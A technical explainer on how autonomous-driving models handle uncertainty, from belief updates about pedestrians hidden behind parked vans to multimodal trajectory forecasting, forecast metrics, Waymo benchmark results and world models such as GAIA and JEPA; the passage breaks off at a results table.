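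The error per step may also rise during the rollout, because the model then predicts from its own outputs, which differ from the real observations it learned from. Mathieu and colleagues fed their predicted frame back in to predict the next one. The score of the network trained on squared error fell from 27.6 on the first frame to 22.5 on the second, roughly tripling the squared error. Later frames are harder to predict anyway, but the score for repeating the last real frame fell only from 28.6 to 26.3. These were sports clips, so the numbers don't carry over to traffic.

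A model can avoid the feedback by predicting the whole path at once. But Wei and colleagues point out that successive positions on such a path may not fit together, so that the predicted car moves in a way no real car can.

### Keeping track of what the car cannot see

The standard account of the partially observable Markov decision process, which Shu and colleagues use for the left turn, is by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Such a process has six parts:

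- S, the possible states, such as "pedestrian behind the van" and "nobody behind the van"
- A, the possible actions, such as wait, creep and go
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the expected reward for taking action a in state s (a cost is a negative reward)
- Ω, the possible observations
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′

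The car's belief b gives each of these states a probability. After each action and observation, the car computes a new belief:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum carries the old belief forward in time, allowing for the ways the state may have changed. Weighting by O then shifts probability toward the states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the model is right, this belief contains everything useful from the past, so the car doesn't need to store the individual observations.

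Suppose there is a 5% chance that one pedestrian is standing behind the van, equally likely to be anywhere in the hidden area. The car creeps forward until it can see half of that area, and nobody is there. If there is a pedestrian, the chance of this observation is one half, and if there isn't, it is certain. For a pedestrian who stands still, the new probability is

0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.025 / 0.975 ≈ 2.6%

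Suppose there is a 5% chance that a pedestrian is in an area ahead of the car, and the pedestrian is equally likely to be in the half the car can see or the half it can't. If perfect sensors detect no one in the visible half, the chance that a pedestrian is present falls to 2.6%. All of that chance is now in the hidden half, which is no safer than before, when its share was 2.5%. If the sensors miss one visible pedestrian in ten, the overall chance falls only to 2.8%.

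People also move. If there is a 1% chance each second that someone walks in behind the van, and nobody leaves, the probability rises back to about 3.5% a second later. Wei and colleagues applied this kind of update to recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. For each nearby vehicle, they drew the area it hides, up to 20 metres away, and spread a belief about possible pedestrians over it. Their model assumes that pedestrians stay still, so as the car moves, the belief should shrink to the places that have been out of sight at every step so far.

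A wrong assumption about movement can also make a car rule out a pedestrian it can't see. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) represents the car's belief as many guesses, each with its own pedestrian. If a guess has the pedestrian walking out from behind an obstacle and nobody appears, an ordinary update lowers its weight. After a few seconds, the car may treat the area behind the obstacle as empty, although it still can't see it. The paper's method resets such a guess to its starting position for as long as that position remains hidden. An exact update would not need the reset if its motion model allowed for people who stand and wait, because seeing nobody come out is not evidence against a pedestrian who is waiting behind the obstacle.

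The starting probability also matters. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) uses the same formula but begins with a uniform distribution, which gives a 50% chance that a pedestrian is on the crossing. Seeing half of the area empty would lower that to 33%. Engineers have to estimate the starting probability, which will differ between a school at half past three and an industrial estate at night.

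### Why a 2.6% chance can decide the action

After the car has crept forward, by far the most probable state is that nobody is behind the van, and a planner that acted on that state alone would go. Kaelbling and colleagues reject planning this way as a general rule, because a sensible action also depends on how uncertain the estimate is.

Suppose waiting has a penalty of 1 and hitting a pedestrian has a penalty of 10,000, and a pedestrian behind the van would step in front of the car one time in ten. If the probability that a pedestrian is there is 2.6%, going has an expected penalty of 0.026 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 26, against 1 for waiting. Going becomes the better choice only when that probability falls below 0.1%, which requires the car to see that about 98% of the hidden area is empty. These penalties are invented, and different values would move the threshold. But whenever the penalty for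 hitting a pedestrian is much larger than the penalty for waiting, the car should choose its action based on the unlikely future.

This makes creeping forward useful in itself, because it can give the car a better view before it commits itself. Kaelbling and colleagues' framework does not need a separate category for such actions, because the same calculation counts both what an action achieves and the information it provides. The later section on acting under several futures covers how fast a car should go near a hidden area.

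Probability alone can't determine which futures a model should keep. *What's Hidden Matters* (2026) selects hidden road users by whether their presence would force a significant change in the car's path. Someone behind a van on a street the car is leaving may be more likely to exist than a pedestrian at a crossing ahead, but still make no difference to the car's plan. Multiplying probability by severity gives a better ranking, but Ma and colleagues warn that it discards information. Two dangers can have the same score even if only one leaves the car room to brake.

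None of this works for a possibility that the model leaves out, because the belief update can give probability only to the states in S. If none of those states has a pedestrian behind the van, the probability of one stays at zero whatever the car observes. According to Wei and colleagues, developers typically train trajectory models as if every object in the scene were visible. A model trained this way leaves out a pedestrian behind the van until they step into the camera's view.

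## How do models represent several possible paths of other road users?

A model can avoid predicting the average path by outputting several paths, each with a probability. This is practical for positions because the output is small. Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, a public benchmark, represents a road user's next eight seconds as 16 positions, or 32 numbers, while a single camera frame has about six million numbers.

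### Mixtures of Gaussians

Many forecasting models output a fixed number K of paths, or modes. For mode k, the network gives a probability pₖ and, for each time step t, a predicted position μₖₜ and a covariance Cₖₜ, which describes how far and in which directions the true position is likely to deviate. The probability density of a path y is then

p(y) = Σₖ pₖ · Πₜ N(yₜ; μₖₜ, Cₖₜ)

where N is the Gaussian bell curve. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, call this Gaussian mixture a de facto standard in the field. The natural training loss is −log p(y) for the path that the road user actually took, so the network lowers its loss by giving that path a higher density.

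If the cyclist passes 2 metres to the left or right of a pile of sand, and the actual paths on each side vary by about half a metre, a mixture of two Gaussians can give a density of 0.40 per metre at the centre of each path and almost zero in the middle of the sand. The best single Gaussian for the same outcomes gives 0.12 at the centre of each path and 0.19 in the middle of the sand.

In practice, this loss often fails to separate the modes. If both modes start in the middle, every recorded cyclist pulls on both equally, and they stay together. Researchers call this mode collapse. The usual remedy is winner-take-all training, which adjusts only the mode k* closest to the recorded path:

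loss = −log pₖ* − Σₜ log N(yₜ; μₖ*ₜ, Cₖ*ₜ)

A mode that starts slightly to the left now learns only from cyclists who pass on the left, so it moves further left.

MultiPath, a forecaster from 2019, uses fixed anchor paths to keep its predicted paths from collapsing into one. Its developers sorted recorded paths into clusters and took one typical path from each, such as a gentle left turn or a hard stop. The network outputs a probability for each anchor and corrections that fit it to the scene. Training matches each example to its nearest anchor, and the anchors can't merge because they never move. But *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) says that a small set of anchors that suits every scene is hard to find, so developers tend to use many.

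Having many modes makes their probabilities less useful. Wu and colleagues show that winner-take-all training works much like K-means, a standard clustering method: each mode ends up at the average of the examples assigned to it. K-means tends to split one large cluster into several pieces. Suppose a forecaster has 64 modes, a common number, with 60 versions of "goes straight" and 4 of "turns left". If 90% of drivers go straight and the probability of each maneuver is split evenly among its modes, each straight path gets 1.5% and each left turn 2.5%. A planner that keeps only the four most probable paths would then keep the four left turns and discard every straight path.

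Wu and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data containing three clusters. They trained five modes on it, and the three most probable modes missed one cluster. They propose either merging nearby paths and adding their probabilities, or recalculating the probabilities so that each example counts partly towards several neighbouring modes. Both can be done after training. Passing all 64 paths to the planner would be slow, and they warn that many improbable paths can make the car brake abruptly in ordinary traffic.

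Zhou and colleagues instead have the network produce its modes one after another, so that each new path can differ from the earlier ones. During training, the first mode that comes close enough to the recorded path counts as the match, even if a later one is closer. Compared with winner-take-all training of the same network, this improved the ranking of the modes (from 0.414 to 0.423 on a score explained below) but increased the best path's average error by 1.4 centimetres.

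### Forecasts with a latent variable

Trajectron++, from 2020, combines a recurrent network, which predicts a path one step at a time, with a latent variable z like the one in Henaff and colleagues' model. Given the scene, the probability of a path is

p(y) = Σ_z p(z) · p(y | z)

Nobody tells the model what each value of z should stand for. During training, a second network q looks at the recorded future and estimates which z fits it. In the standard form of this method, the loss is

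loss = −E_q[log p(y | z)] + KL(q(z | y) ‖ p(z))

The first term is small when the chosen z leads to the recorded path. The second measures how far q's estimate, which uses the future path, differs from p(z), which the model estimates from the past alone. The second term matters because only p(z) is available on the road.

The second term can bring back mode collapse, because the easiest way to make it zero is for z to carry no information, and then every z produces the same forecast. The recurrent network's errors also build up over a long forecast. If z is continuous, the sum becomes an integral that the model usually can't calculate exactly. Wu and colleagues note that the uncertainty a planner needs is hard to estimate with forecasters that lack an explicit likelihood.

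### Motion as a sequence of tokens

MotionLM, a Waymo forecaster from 2023, predicts motion the way a language model predicts text. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary of small movements. The loss is the sum over all steps of the negative log probability of the token that matches the recorded movement. Token probabilities can have any number of peaks, so the model doesn't need a Gaussian. SMART, a related model, uses short pieces of recorded motion as its tokens.

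Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) use MotionLM's design in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. Their model produces one token per road user every half second. Each token gives the change in displacement from one step to the next, so the middle token keeps the velocity constant. Suppose this change can take 13 values along each of two axes, from −1.5 to +1.5 metres in steps of 25 centimetres. (These sizes are invented.) That makes 169 tokens and covers accelerations of up to 6 metres per second squared along each axis.

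Rounding to such a grid can cause large errors. A car that brakes gently, at 0.4 metres per second squared, travels 10 centimetres less in each half second than in the one before. That change rounds to zero on a 25-centimetre grid, so a simple conversion produces a car that never slows down and is about 13 metres too far along after eight seconds. Choosing each token so that the resulting *position* is as close as possible to the true one prevents this. The tokens then alternate between no braking and harder braking, and the position is never off by more than 12.5 centimetres in either direction. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the coarse grid may help by hiding small errors that would otherwise compound.

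A token model produces one random path at a time, so estimating the probability of a left turn requires drawing many paths and counting how many turn left. Baniodeh and colleagues draw 64 paths and group them into 12 clusters. A future with a 1% probability is missing from 64 draws more than half the time. *VL-DPO* (2026) uses the same design to predict the path of the self-driving car itself.

### Diffusion over paths

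A diffusion model learns to recover recorded paths from copies with random noise of varying strength added, using squared error as the loss. To make a forecast, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

Squared error caused the averaging problem in the previous section, but here the network also receives a noisy path, which helps indicate which future to choose. Suppose the noisy position of the cyclist is 1 metre to the left of the sand's centre. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 metres, this position is weak evidence of the true side, and the best estimate is 0.25 metres left, still in the sand. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the best estimate is 1.93 metres left. The estimates therefore start near the average in the early steps and move to one side as the noise decreases. Different random starts can lead to different sides.

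A diffusion model needs many passes through its network to make each forecast. Zhou and colleagues say that trajectory diffusion models, such as MotionDiffuser, cover the possible futures better but are less suitable for a car's onboard computer because of the computation this takes. Like a token model, a diffusion model needs many samples to show how likely a rare future is.

### Separate and joint forecasts

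All four methods can forecast each road user separately or several together. For the two cars that meet at a narrow gap, separate forecasts imply a 25% chance that both go. A joint forecast avoids this by assigning probabilities to combinations: 50% to "A goes, B waits", 50% to "B goes, A waits", and 0% to both going or both waiting.

Combining separate forecasts also takes a lot of computation, since six paths for each of eight road users make about 1.7 million combinations. Zhou and colleagues' network instead outputs six joint modes, each containing one path for every road user. The network exchanges information between those paths before it finalises them, so that one car can yield to another in the forecast. It then ranks the modes by giving each a single score for the whole scene. Six joint modes can cover two road users quite well, but for eight they must leave out most combinations.

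Token models handle interaction step by step. In Baniodeh and colleagues' version, the probability of everyone's next movement is

p(Aₜ | A₍<ₜ₎, S) = Πₘ p(aₜᵐ | A₍<ₜ₎, S)

where S is the scene, A₍<ₜ₎ is everything that all road users have done so far, and aₜᵐ is the next token of road user m. Within one half-second step, the road users move independently, so both cars at the gap may start forward together. At the next step, the model's input includes both movements, and it can predict that one of them brakes. Real drivers sometimes do the same.

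### How researchers score a forecast

A recording shows only one of the possible futures, so researchers have to judge a whole set of predicted paths by the single path that someone took. The most common measure takes the distance between that path and the closest prediction:

minADE = minₖ (1/T) Σₜ ‖μₖₜ − yₜ‖

The minimum average displacement error, minADE, is the average distance between the predicted and actual positions along whichever of the K predicted paths has the smallest average. The minimum final displacement error, minFDE, uses only the last position. Both are called best-of-K measures because the other K − 1 paths don't affect the result.

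Best-of-K measures reward forecasters for spreading out their predicted paths. Suppose 90% of drivers at a junction go straight, 5% turn left and 5% turn right, and a forecaster may submit three paths. If it draws them at random from these probabilities, it will usually submit "straight" three times, and it will miss the driver's choice about 9% of the time. A forecaster that always submits one path of each kind never misses, so it scores better, even though its three paths don't show that turning is rare.

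They also ignore the stated probabilities. At the left turn, the grey car keeps its speed 70% of the time and brakes 30% of the time, and the two outcomes are 18 metres apart after three seconds. Here are the average scores of three forecasts that all contain both outcomes exactly but give them different probabilities (lower is better in every column):

| Stated chance that the grey car keeps its speed | Best-of-two error | Brier-style addition | Probability-weighted error | Log loss |
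|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (correct) | 0 m | 0.21 | 7.6 m | 0.61 |
| 99% | 0 m | 0.29 | 5.5 m | 1.39 |
| 1% | 0 m | 0.69 | 12.5 m | 3.23 |

The last forecast would encourage the turning car to pull out in front of the grey car, yet its best-of-two error is perfect.

The Brier-style addition is a partial remedy. *LMR* (2023) describes it, and *Recover to Predict* (2026) still uses it. It adds (1 − p)² to the distance error, where p is the probability the forecast gives to the closest path. The disastrous forecast scores only about half a point worse than the correct one, and a forecaster could make up that difference by being half a metre more accurate elsewhere. With more than two paths, the addition also rewards overconfidence. If the true probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20%, a forecast of about 71%, 14% and 14% gets the best score on average.

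Baniodeh and colleagues also report the average error over all paths, weighted by their probabilities. In the table, the 99% forecast scores better on this measure than the correct one, because any probability given to the less likely outcome adds to the average error. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a review of pedestrian forecasting, describes another measure, which summarises the best-of-K error over many values of K to judge the whole set of predictions.

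Log loss, the negative logarithm of the likelihood, ranks the three forecasts sensibly. It is a *strictly proper* score, as *DD-MDN* (2026) notes, which means that only the true probabilities give the best average result. For a single Gaussian it has two parts, apart from a constant:

½ d² + ½ log det C

Here d is the error measured relative to the predicted spread, and C is the covariance. A forecaster can reduce the term containing d by predicting a wide spread, but that increases the term containing C. However, one path that was given almost no probability can dominate the average.

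Best-of-K scores are even more misleading when a forecast covers several road users. Suppose a forecaster's two samples for the narrow gap are "both go" and "both wait", but A actually goes and B waits. Scoring each road user separately takes A's path from the first sample and B's from the second, so the error is zero. *Joint Metrics Matter* (2023) calls this mixing and matching and recommends averaging the error over all road users in each sample before picking the best sample. If going and waiting are 10 metres apart, each sample then has an average error of 5 metres.

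The miss rate measures how often none of the K forecasts comes close enough to the actual path. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction*, which scores joint forecasts for two road users, allows errors of up to 3 metres sideways and 6 metres lengthwise after eight seconds, and half those distances for slow road users. *Recover to Predict* uses a fixed limit of 2 metres at the end of the path.

Waymo ranks entries by a measure called Soft mAP, which sorts predictions by confidence and gives a higher score when the correct ones are near the top. It does this separately for each kind of manoeuvre and averages the results, so U-turns count as much as driving straight. But Soft mAP uses only the order of the confidences, which don't have to add up to 1. Dividing them all by ten would leave the score unchanged, so a forecaster can rank first with probabilities that a planner can't use directly.

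Researchers can check a model's probabilities directly by measuring calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. They collect all the cases in which the model predicted, for example, a 30% risk and count how often the event happened. According to *AeroCast* (2026), the probabilities from most forecasters that output several paths are tested only indirectly, through best-of-K error (the error of the closest of K predicted paths) or the diversity of the paths.

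*CoSel* (2026), a driving system that shares data between cars and roadside sensors, is an exception. In tests in two simulated towns, the probabilities it assigned to its modes differed from the observed frequencies by only about one percentage point on average. The collision risks it calculated from its forecasts were less accurate. With roadside sensors, a predicted risk of 35% corresponded to contact in 24% of cases, and 65% to 46%, so the system overestimated these risks. But when the car had only its own sensors, 7.1% of the trajectories with a predicted risk of zero hit someone. Roadside sensors reduced this to 2.9%.

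Calibration alone isn't sufficient. If 30% of oncoming drivers brake, a model that gives every driver a 30% chance of braking is perfectly calibrated, but it assigns the same probability to a driver who is slowing down as to one who is speeding up.

### Results on Waymo's data

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains more than 500,000 recorded traffic segments. Waymo's *Challenges* announces no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. Zhou and colleagues' Parallel ModeSeq won the 2025 competition for joint forecasts. These are the results that they list for it in May 2026, with two older entries. Each forecaster submits six joint forecasts for a pair of interacting road users, and the figures are averages over forecasts of 3, 5 and 8 seconds:

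| Forecaster | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate | Soft mAP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's baseline, a simple recurrent network | 1.91 m | 5.03 m | 78% | 0.07 |
| IMPACT | 0.97 m | 2.27 m | 43% | 0.27 |
| Parallel ModeSeq | 0.77 m | 1.69 m | 38% | 0.30 |

The best entry takes about 48 milliseconds per scene, fast enough for a car that plans ten times a second. It predicts the paths of two road users jointly, but in 38% of cases none of its six forecasts was close enough to the actual paths of both. For pairs with a cyclist, the figure was 49%. In 19% of cases, its highest-confidence forecast had at least one of the two overlapping the other or another object.

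Separate forecasts score better on their own benchmark than joint forecasts do on theirs. An ensemble of the earlier ModeSeq models misses 12% of road users, and the best of its six paths is off by 0.57 metres on average. MTR v3, which also uses laser-scanner data, misses 11%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the joint results, because Waymo picks the pairs for their interesting interactions and a joint forecast has to be right about both road users at once.

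### Do larger models forecast better?

Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo tested whether forecasting improves predictably with more computing power, as language modelling does. They trained 84 models with 900,000 to 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of human driving, covering 5.6 million miles. Each model received five seconds of history and predicted the next eleven seconds for eight road users together.

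The loss fell roughly as a power law of the computing power C used for training. The number of parameters should grow as C^0.63 and the number of training examples as C^0.44 to make the best use of that power. Ten times the computing power therefore requires a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples. The best forecasting model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model for the same computing power, which helps in a car because the model has to produce forecasts quickly.

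The curve began to flatten at the largest budgets, and a power law plus a constant fitted it better. The constant could be the aleatoric uncertainty of traffic, which no model can remove. Baniodeh and colleagues also suggest less fundamental explanations, including overlapping training examples and the limited information the models receive about each scene.

The researchers drew between 8 and 1,024 sample paths and reduced them to six. Drawing more samples reduced the distance errors and improved the coverage of different manoeuvres, but with diminishing returns. Beyond a certain point, a larger model was a better use of the same computing power.

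They then gave the models a route and let them drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. Some of the other vehicles replayed recordings, and others were sim agents, learned models that react to the car. Models with more training compute failed less often, whereas earlier studies had found that good open-loop scores often don't carry over to closed-loop driving. Baniodeh and colleagues attribute the difference from those studies partly to their more controlled comparison, in which only the scale of the model changed. But failures included both collisions and runs in which the car got much further or much less far along the route than the human driver did. Some of the drop in failures may therefore reflect closer imitation of human drivers, and the total doesn't show how much of it came from fewer collisions.

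Predicting other road users also helped the models drive. Models trained without the self-driving car's own path could still predict it reasonably well, and ten miles of watching other road users were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations by a human driver in the car. A car passes many other road users on every trip, so this extra data is easy to collect. It helps less with the rarest events, because at the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 5.6 million miles of driving would include only 0.06 deaths on average.

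## How do models represent the uncertain future of a whole camera scene?

Path forecasts start from a list of road users that a perception system has found. They leave out anything the system missed and anything that isn't a road user, such as a mattress sliding off a roof rack. A model that predicts what the cameras will see next could cover these too, but it has to represent uncertainty about millions of numbers instead of 32 per road user. LeCun argues that probability distributions are unsuitable for this, and that machines shouldn't try to predict pixels. Companies such as Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, have built models that generate realistic driving video.

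### The sum over all images

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

P(word i) = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

Normalisation means dividing by the sum so that the probabilities add up to 1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the sum has 50,000 terms, which a computer can add almost instantly.

Dawid and LeCun write the same formula for a continuous output, such as the next camera frame y given the present frame x:

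P(y | x) = exp(−βF(x, y)) / ∫ exp(−βF(x, y′)) dy′

F(x, y) is an *energy*, a score that is low when y is a plausible continuation of x, and β determines how quickly the probability falls as the energy rises. The sum is now an integral over every possible image. There are about 10 to the power of 241 possible greyscale images of 10 × 10 pixels with 256 brightness levels, and about 10 to the power of 15 million possible full colour frames. Estimating the integral from randomly chosen images doesn't help much, because nearly all possible images are noise.

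The normalising integral is hard to compute when the energy function can have any shape. If a model gives each pixel its own bell curve, the integral has a simple formula. But the pixels are then independent, so the model can put the cyclist on both sides of the sand at once, as a map of separate probabilities can. Dawid and LeCun's statement that nobody knows how to represent such distributions properly is too strong if taken literally, because a model can be normalised if its form is restricted. They themselves mention normalising flows, networks whose design guarantees normalisation.

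They also object to the usual training goal of maximising the probability density of the recorded frames. Density has no upper limit, so a model can keep improving its score by narrowing the low-energy region around those frames. If one pixel always shows the car's own black bonnet, the model can raise the density indefinitely by predicting an ever narrower range of values for that pixel, without learning anything about traffic.

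Predicting every pixel also means predicting irrelevant detail. Suppose a tree fills a tenth of the frame, about 207,000 pixels, and a distant pedestrian fills 1,000. If the error per pixel is the same for both, reducing the error on the tree by half a percent reduces the total error about as much as predicting the pedestrian perfectly.

### A latent variable with a price on information

One way around the integral is to let a latent variable z select the future, as Henaff and colleagues' highway-driving model and the path forecaster Trajectron++ do. Here the network outputs a whole frame for each value of z. If q is again the second network, which sees the real future during training, the loss is

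loss = E_q[‖y − ŷ(x, z)‖²] + β · KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z))

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real frame y and the predicted frame ŷ. The second part, the divergence from the prior p(z), measures how much information z carries about the real frame. Here β sets how heavily the loss penalizes that information, and is unrelated to the β in the energy formula.

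LeCun (2022), in *From Machine Learning to Autonomous Intelligence*, explains the second part with cubes. Suppose the prior spreads z evenly over a large d-dimensional cube with sides of length r, and q narrows it to a small cube with sides of length s. The large cube holds (r/s)ᵈ small ones, so picking one conveys d · log₂(r/s) bits. With 10 dimensions and s equal to half of r, that is 10 bits, enough to pick one of 1,024 futures.

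If the small cube grows to fill the large one, z carries no information about the next frame and the network predicts the average again. If the small cube shrinks to a point, z can contain a complete copy of the next frame. The training error is then close to zero, but the model is useless on the road, where the next frame isn't available yet and z has to come from the prior.

With a suitable penalty per bit, z encodes the large differences first. The dark cyclist on the pale road, for example, covers 1,000 pixels on either the left or the right. The average picture is wrong by 60 brightness levels in 2,000 pixels, a total squared error of 7.2 million, and a single bit ("left" or "right") removes all of it. A bit used on one flickering leaf pixel, with a typical deviation of 20 levels, reduces the squared error by at most about 300. If the penalty is between those two values, z encodes the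 cyclist's side but not the leaf, which stays blurred.

That is what a driver needs, but the loss weights differences by pixels and contrast, not by danger. One bit about a 50,000-pixel advertising screen that switches between two equally contrasting pictures would reduce the loss 25 times as much as one bit about the cyclist.

### Video as a sequence of tokens

GAIA-1, which Wayve presented in 2023, makes video resemble text. One network compresses each frame of 288 × 512 pixels into a grid of 576 tokens, each of them one of 8,192 possible codes. A second network then predicts the tokens one after another, given the earlier frames, the car's actions and optionally a text description. The probability of a whole frame is a product:

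P(frame | x) = Πᵢ P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens, x)

The probability of a frame is the product of 576 factors, each a softmax over 8,192 codes. There are about 10 to the power of 2,254 possible token frames, but computing the exact, normalised probability of any one of them takes only 576 sums, with 4.7 million terms in total. A model that produces its output in pieces can therefore assign a probability to every possible frame, even though, as Dawid and LeCun point out, nobody can list them all.

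A planner needs the probability that a pedestrian steps out, which is the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences in which one does. The exact probability of a single frame is therefore of little use to it. In practice, the planner has to estimate the sum by drawing samples and counting those in which a pedestrian steps out, as with motion tokens.

Each frame is also compressed before the network predicts anything. Its 576 tokens hold 7,488 bits, about 470 times fewer than the original frame, and each token stands for a patch of 16 × 16 pixels. If a distant pedestrian disappears in the compression, better token prediction cannot recover them. Speed is also a problem because the network has to produce the tokens in order, and eight seconds of video from one camera at GAIA-1's 6.25 frames a second require 28,800 of them.

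GAIA-1's last stage is a diffusion model that turns the tokens back into smooth video. For this reason, *Drive&Gen* (2025), a study that tests driving systems and video generators against each other, groups GAIA-1 with video diffusion models.

### Diffusion and flow matching

GAIA-2, from 2025, drops the tokens. It compresses video from several cameras into an array of continuous numbers and generates new arrays by flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method that some path forecasters use. Training repeats four steps:

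1. Take the compressed array y of a real video and an array n of random noise of the same size.
2. Mix them in a random proportion t between 0 and 1, giving (1 − t)n + ty.
3. Show the network the mixture, the proportion and the conditions, such as the car's speed and steering.
4. Let the network predict the direction from noise to video, y − n, and penalise the squared error.

To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the predicted direction until t reaches 1. This doesn't require a sum over all images. The result is sharp because the network's average narrows to a single future as the noise fades, which is also why diffusion over paths picks one side of the sand.

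GAIA-2 also lets users specify the weather, the road layout and the positions of other road users. Its successor GAIA-3, which Wayve announced at the end of 2025, is larger and meant mainly for testing driving software. Waymo has its own generative world model, which a later section discusses.

This kind of control is valuable for testing, since an engineer can request a scene in which a pedestrian steps out and watch what the software does. Planning also requires knowing how likely the pedestrian is to step out, and a requested scene contains no information about that. Without such a request, the model generates the event about as often as its training data suggests. A planner would then have to generate 299 videos for every action it considers to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-hundred future at least once.

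### Energies instead of probabilities

LeCun's own proposal starts by leaving out the denominator. An energy-based model computes only F(x, y), and its user looks for values of y with low energy. Take the cyclist again, let y be the position in metres from the middle of the sand, and let z be −1 or +1:

E(y, z) = (y − 2z)²  and  F(y) = min over z of E(y, z)

The energy is 0 two metres to the left or right, and 4 in the middle of the sand. This model represents both futures, with a ridge of high energy between them, without summing over all possible futures.

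The formula above can convert the energies into probabilities if the number of options is small. Suppose the grey car at the left turn has an energy of 1 for keeping its speed, 2 for braking and 5 for swerving. With β = 1, the probabilities are 72%, 27% and 1%. With β = 2, they are 88%, 12% and 0.03%. The ranking is the same, but the planner would treat these forecasts very differently, and a model that has learned only to rank the outcomes provides no basis for choosing β. Dawid and LeCun acknowledge that energies have arbitrary units, which makes it hard to interpret uncertainty or combine two models that were trained separately.

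They consider the loss acceptable. In their driving example, they argue that the car only has to choose the correct action, so the probabilities of the other actions don't matter as long as they are smaller. This is right if y stands for the car's own decision, but small probabilities can change which action is best if y stands for what other people will do. At the parked van, a 2.6% chance of a hidden pedestrian made waiting the better choice, which a ranking alone could not have shown.

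Energy-based models can fail in a way researchers call collapse. Suppose z in the cyclist example could be any number instead of only −1 or +1. Every position y would then have a z that fits it perfectly, so the energy would be zero everywhere, including on the sand. Dawid and LeCun warn that every model that can give several predictions for one input is susceptible to collapse.

Training can prevent collapse in two ways. *Contrastive* methods show the model wrong answers ŷ as well as right ones and raise the energy of the wrong ones, for example with the loss

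max(0, F(x, y) − F(x, ŷ) + m)

This is zero once the wrong answer's energy exceeds the right one's by a margin m. For a single position, a few wrong examples would cover the possibilities. An image can be wrong in so many ways that the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Regularised* methods instead limit how much of the space can have low energy. Restricting z to two values does this in the cyclist example, and the penalty on information does it in the variational loss.

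### Predicting a representation

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, combines an energy with a decision not to predict pixels. One encoder turns the present frame x into a list of numbers s_x, its representation, and another turns the future frame y into s_y. A predictor estimates s_y from s_x, the car's action a and a latent variable z. The energy is the distance between the estimate and the real thing:

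E = ‖s_y − Pred(s_x, a, z)‖²

This design handles uncertainty through both the encoder and the variable z. The encoder can map futures that differ only in unimportant details, such as the arrangement of leaves, to the same representation, so the predictor doesn't have to guess those details. Differences that matter, such as which side the cyclist takes, should remain in s_y, and z selects which of these outcomes the predictor represents. With z = −1 the predictor outputs the representation of a cyclist on the left, and with z = +1 one on the right.

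A drawback of a JEPA is that it gives no probability for a frame. LeCun points out that it could do so only if the encoder were invertible, meaning that one could recover the whole image from its representation. But an invertible encoder would keep all the information in the image, and a JEPA is designed to discard some of it.

A JEPA also collapses easily. If both encoders output the same constant for every image, the prediction is always correct but useless. LeCun therefore proposes keeping as much information as possible in s_x and s_y while keeping the prediction error and the information in z small. A method called VICReg aims to preserve the information in s_x and s_y by adding one penalty when any number in the representation varies too little across a batch of images, and another when two of the numbers vary together. Other systems avoid collapse by using a pretrained encoder and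 leaving it unchanged.

None of these goals includes safety. Minimising prediction error favours dropping whatever is hard to predict, which includes the leaves but also the pedestrian who may come out from behind the van. The information terms counteract this, but they reward keeping information of any kind. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that Zidan and colleagues describe, avoids this by predicting only the quantities its planning uses. A driving model could do something similar, but it would need a cost function that already covers everything that matters on the road.

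### V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned from a million hours of unlabelled video and a million images, according to LeCun's slides from April 2026. Training hides parts of each clip, and the network predicts the representation of the full clip from the rest. Meta's researchers then trained a predictor that takes a robot's actions as input on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, and tested it on arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings.

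The robot received a photograph of the goal and searched for actions whose predicted outcome had a representation close to that of the photograph. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes when the researchers used Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia, in the same role. Sixteen seconds is still twice as long as the whole forecast a car needs at the left turn.

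Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, made a JEPA small enough to plan much faster. It has 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics processor in a few hours, and represents a picture of 224 × 224 pixels by 192 numbers. Its loss has only two terms:

loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Here zₜ₊₁ is the representation of the next frame, not a latent variable that selects an outcome, and ẑₜ₊₁ is the model's prediction of zₜ₊₁. SIGReg prevents collapse, in which all images get the same representation. It projects the representations Z of a batch of images onto 1,024 random directions and penalizes the values along each direction for deviating from a standard bell curve. Collapsed representations would form a single spike along every direction, so the penalty would be high.

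To plan, the program generates 300 random sequences of actions, predicts where each one leads, and keeps the 30 whose final representation is closest to that of the goal picture. It then draws 300 new sequences similar to those 30 and repeats the process up to 30 times. A complete plan takes less than a second, which is up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, an earlier model that uses a frozen encoder and represents each picture with about 200 times as many tokens.

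The main test was Push-T, a simulated task in which the program pushes a T-shaped block into a given position:

| Model | Success rate on Push-T |
|---|---|
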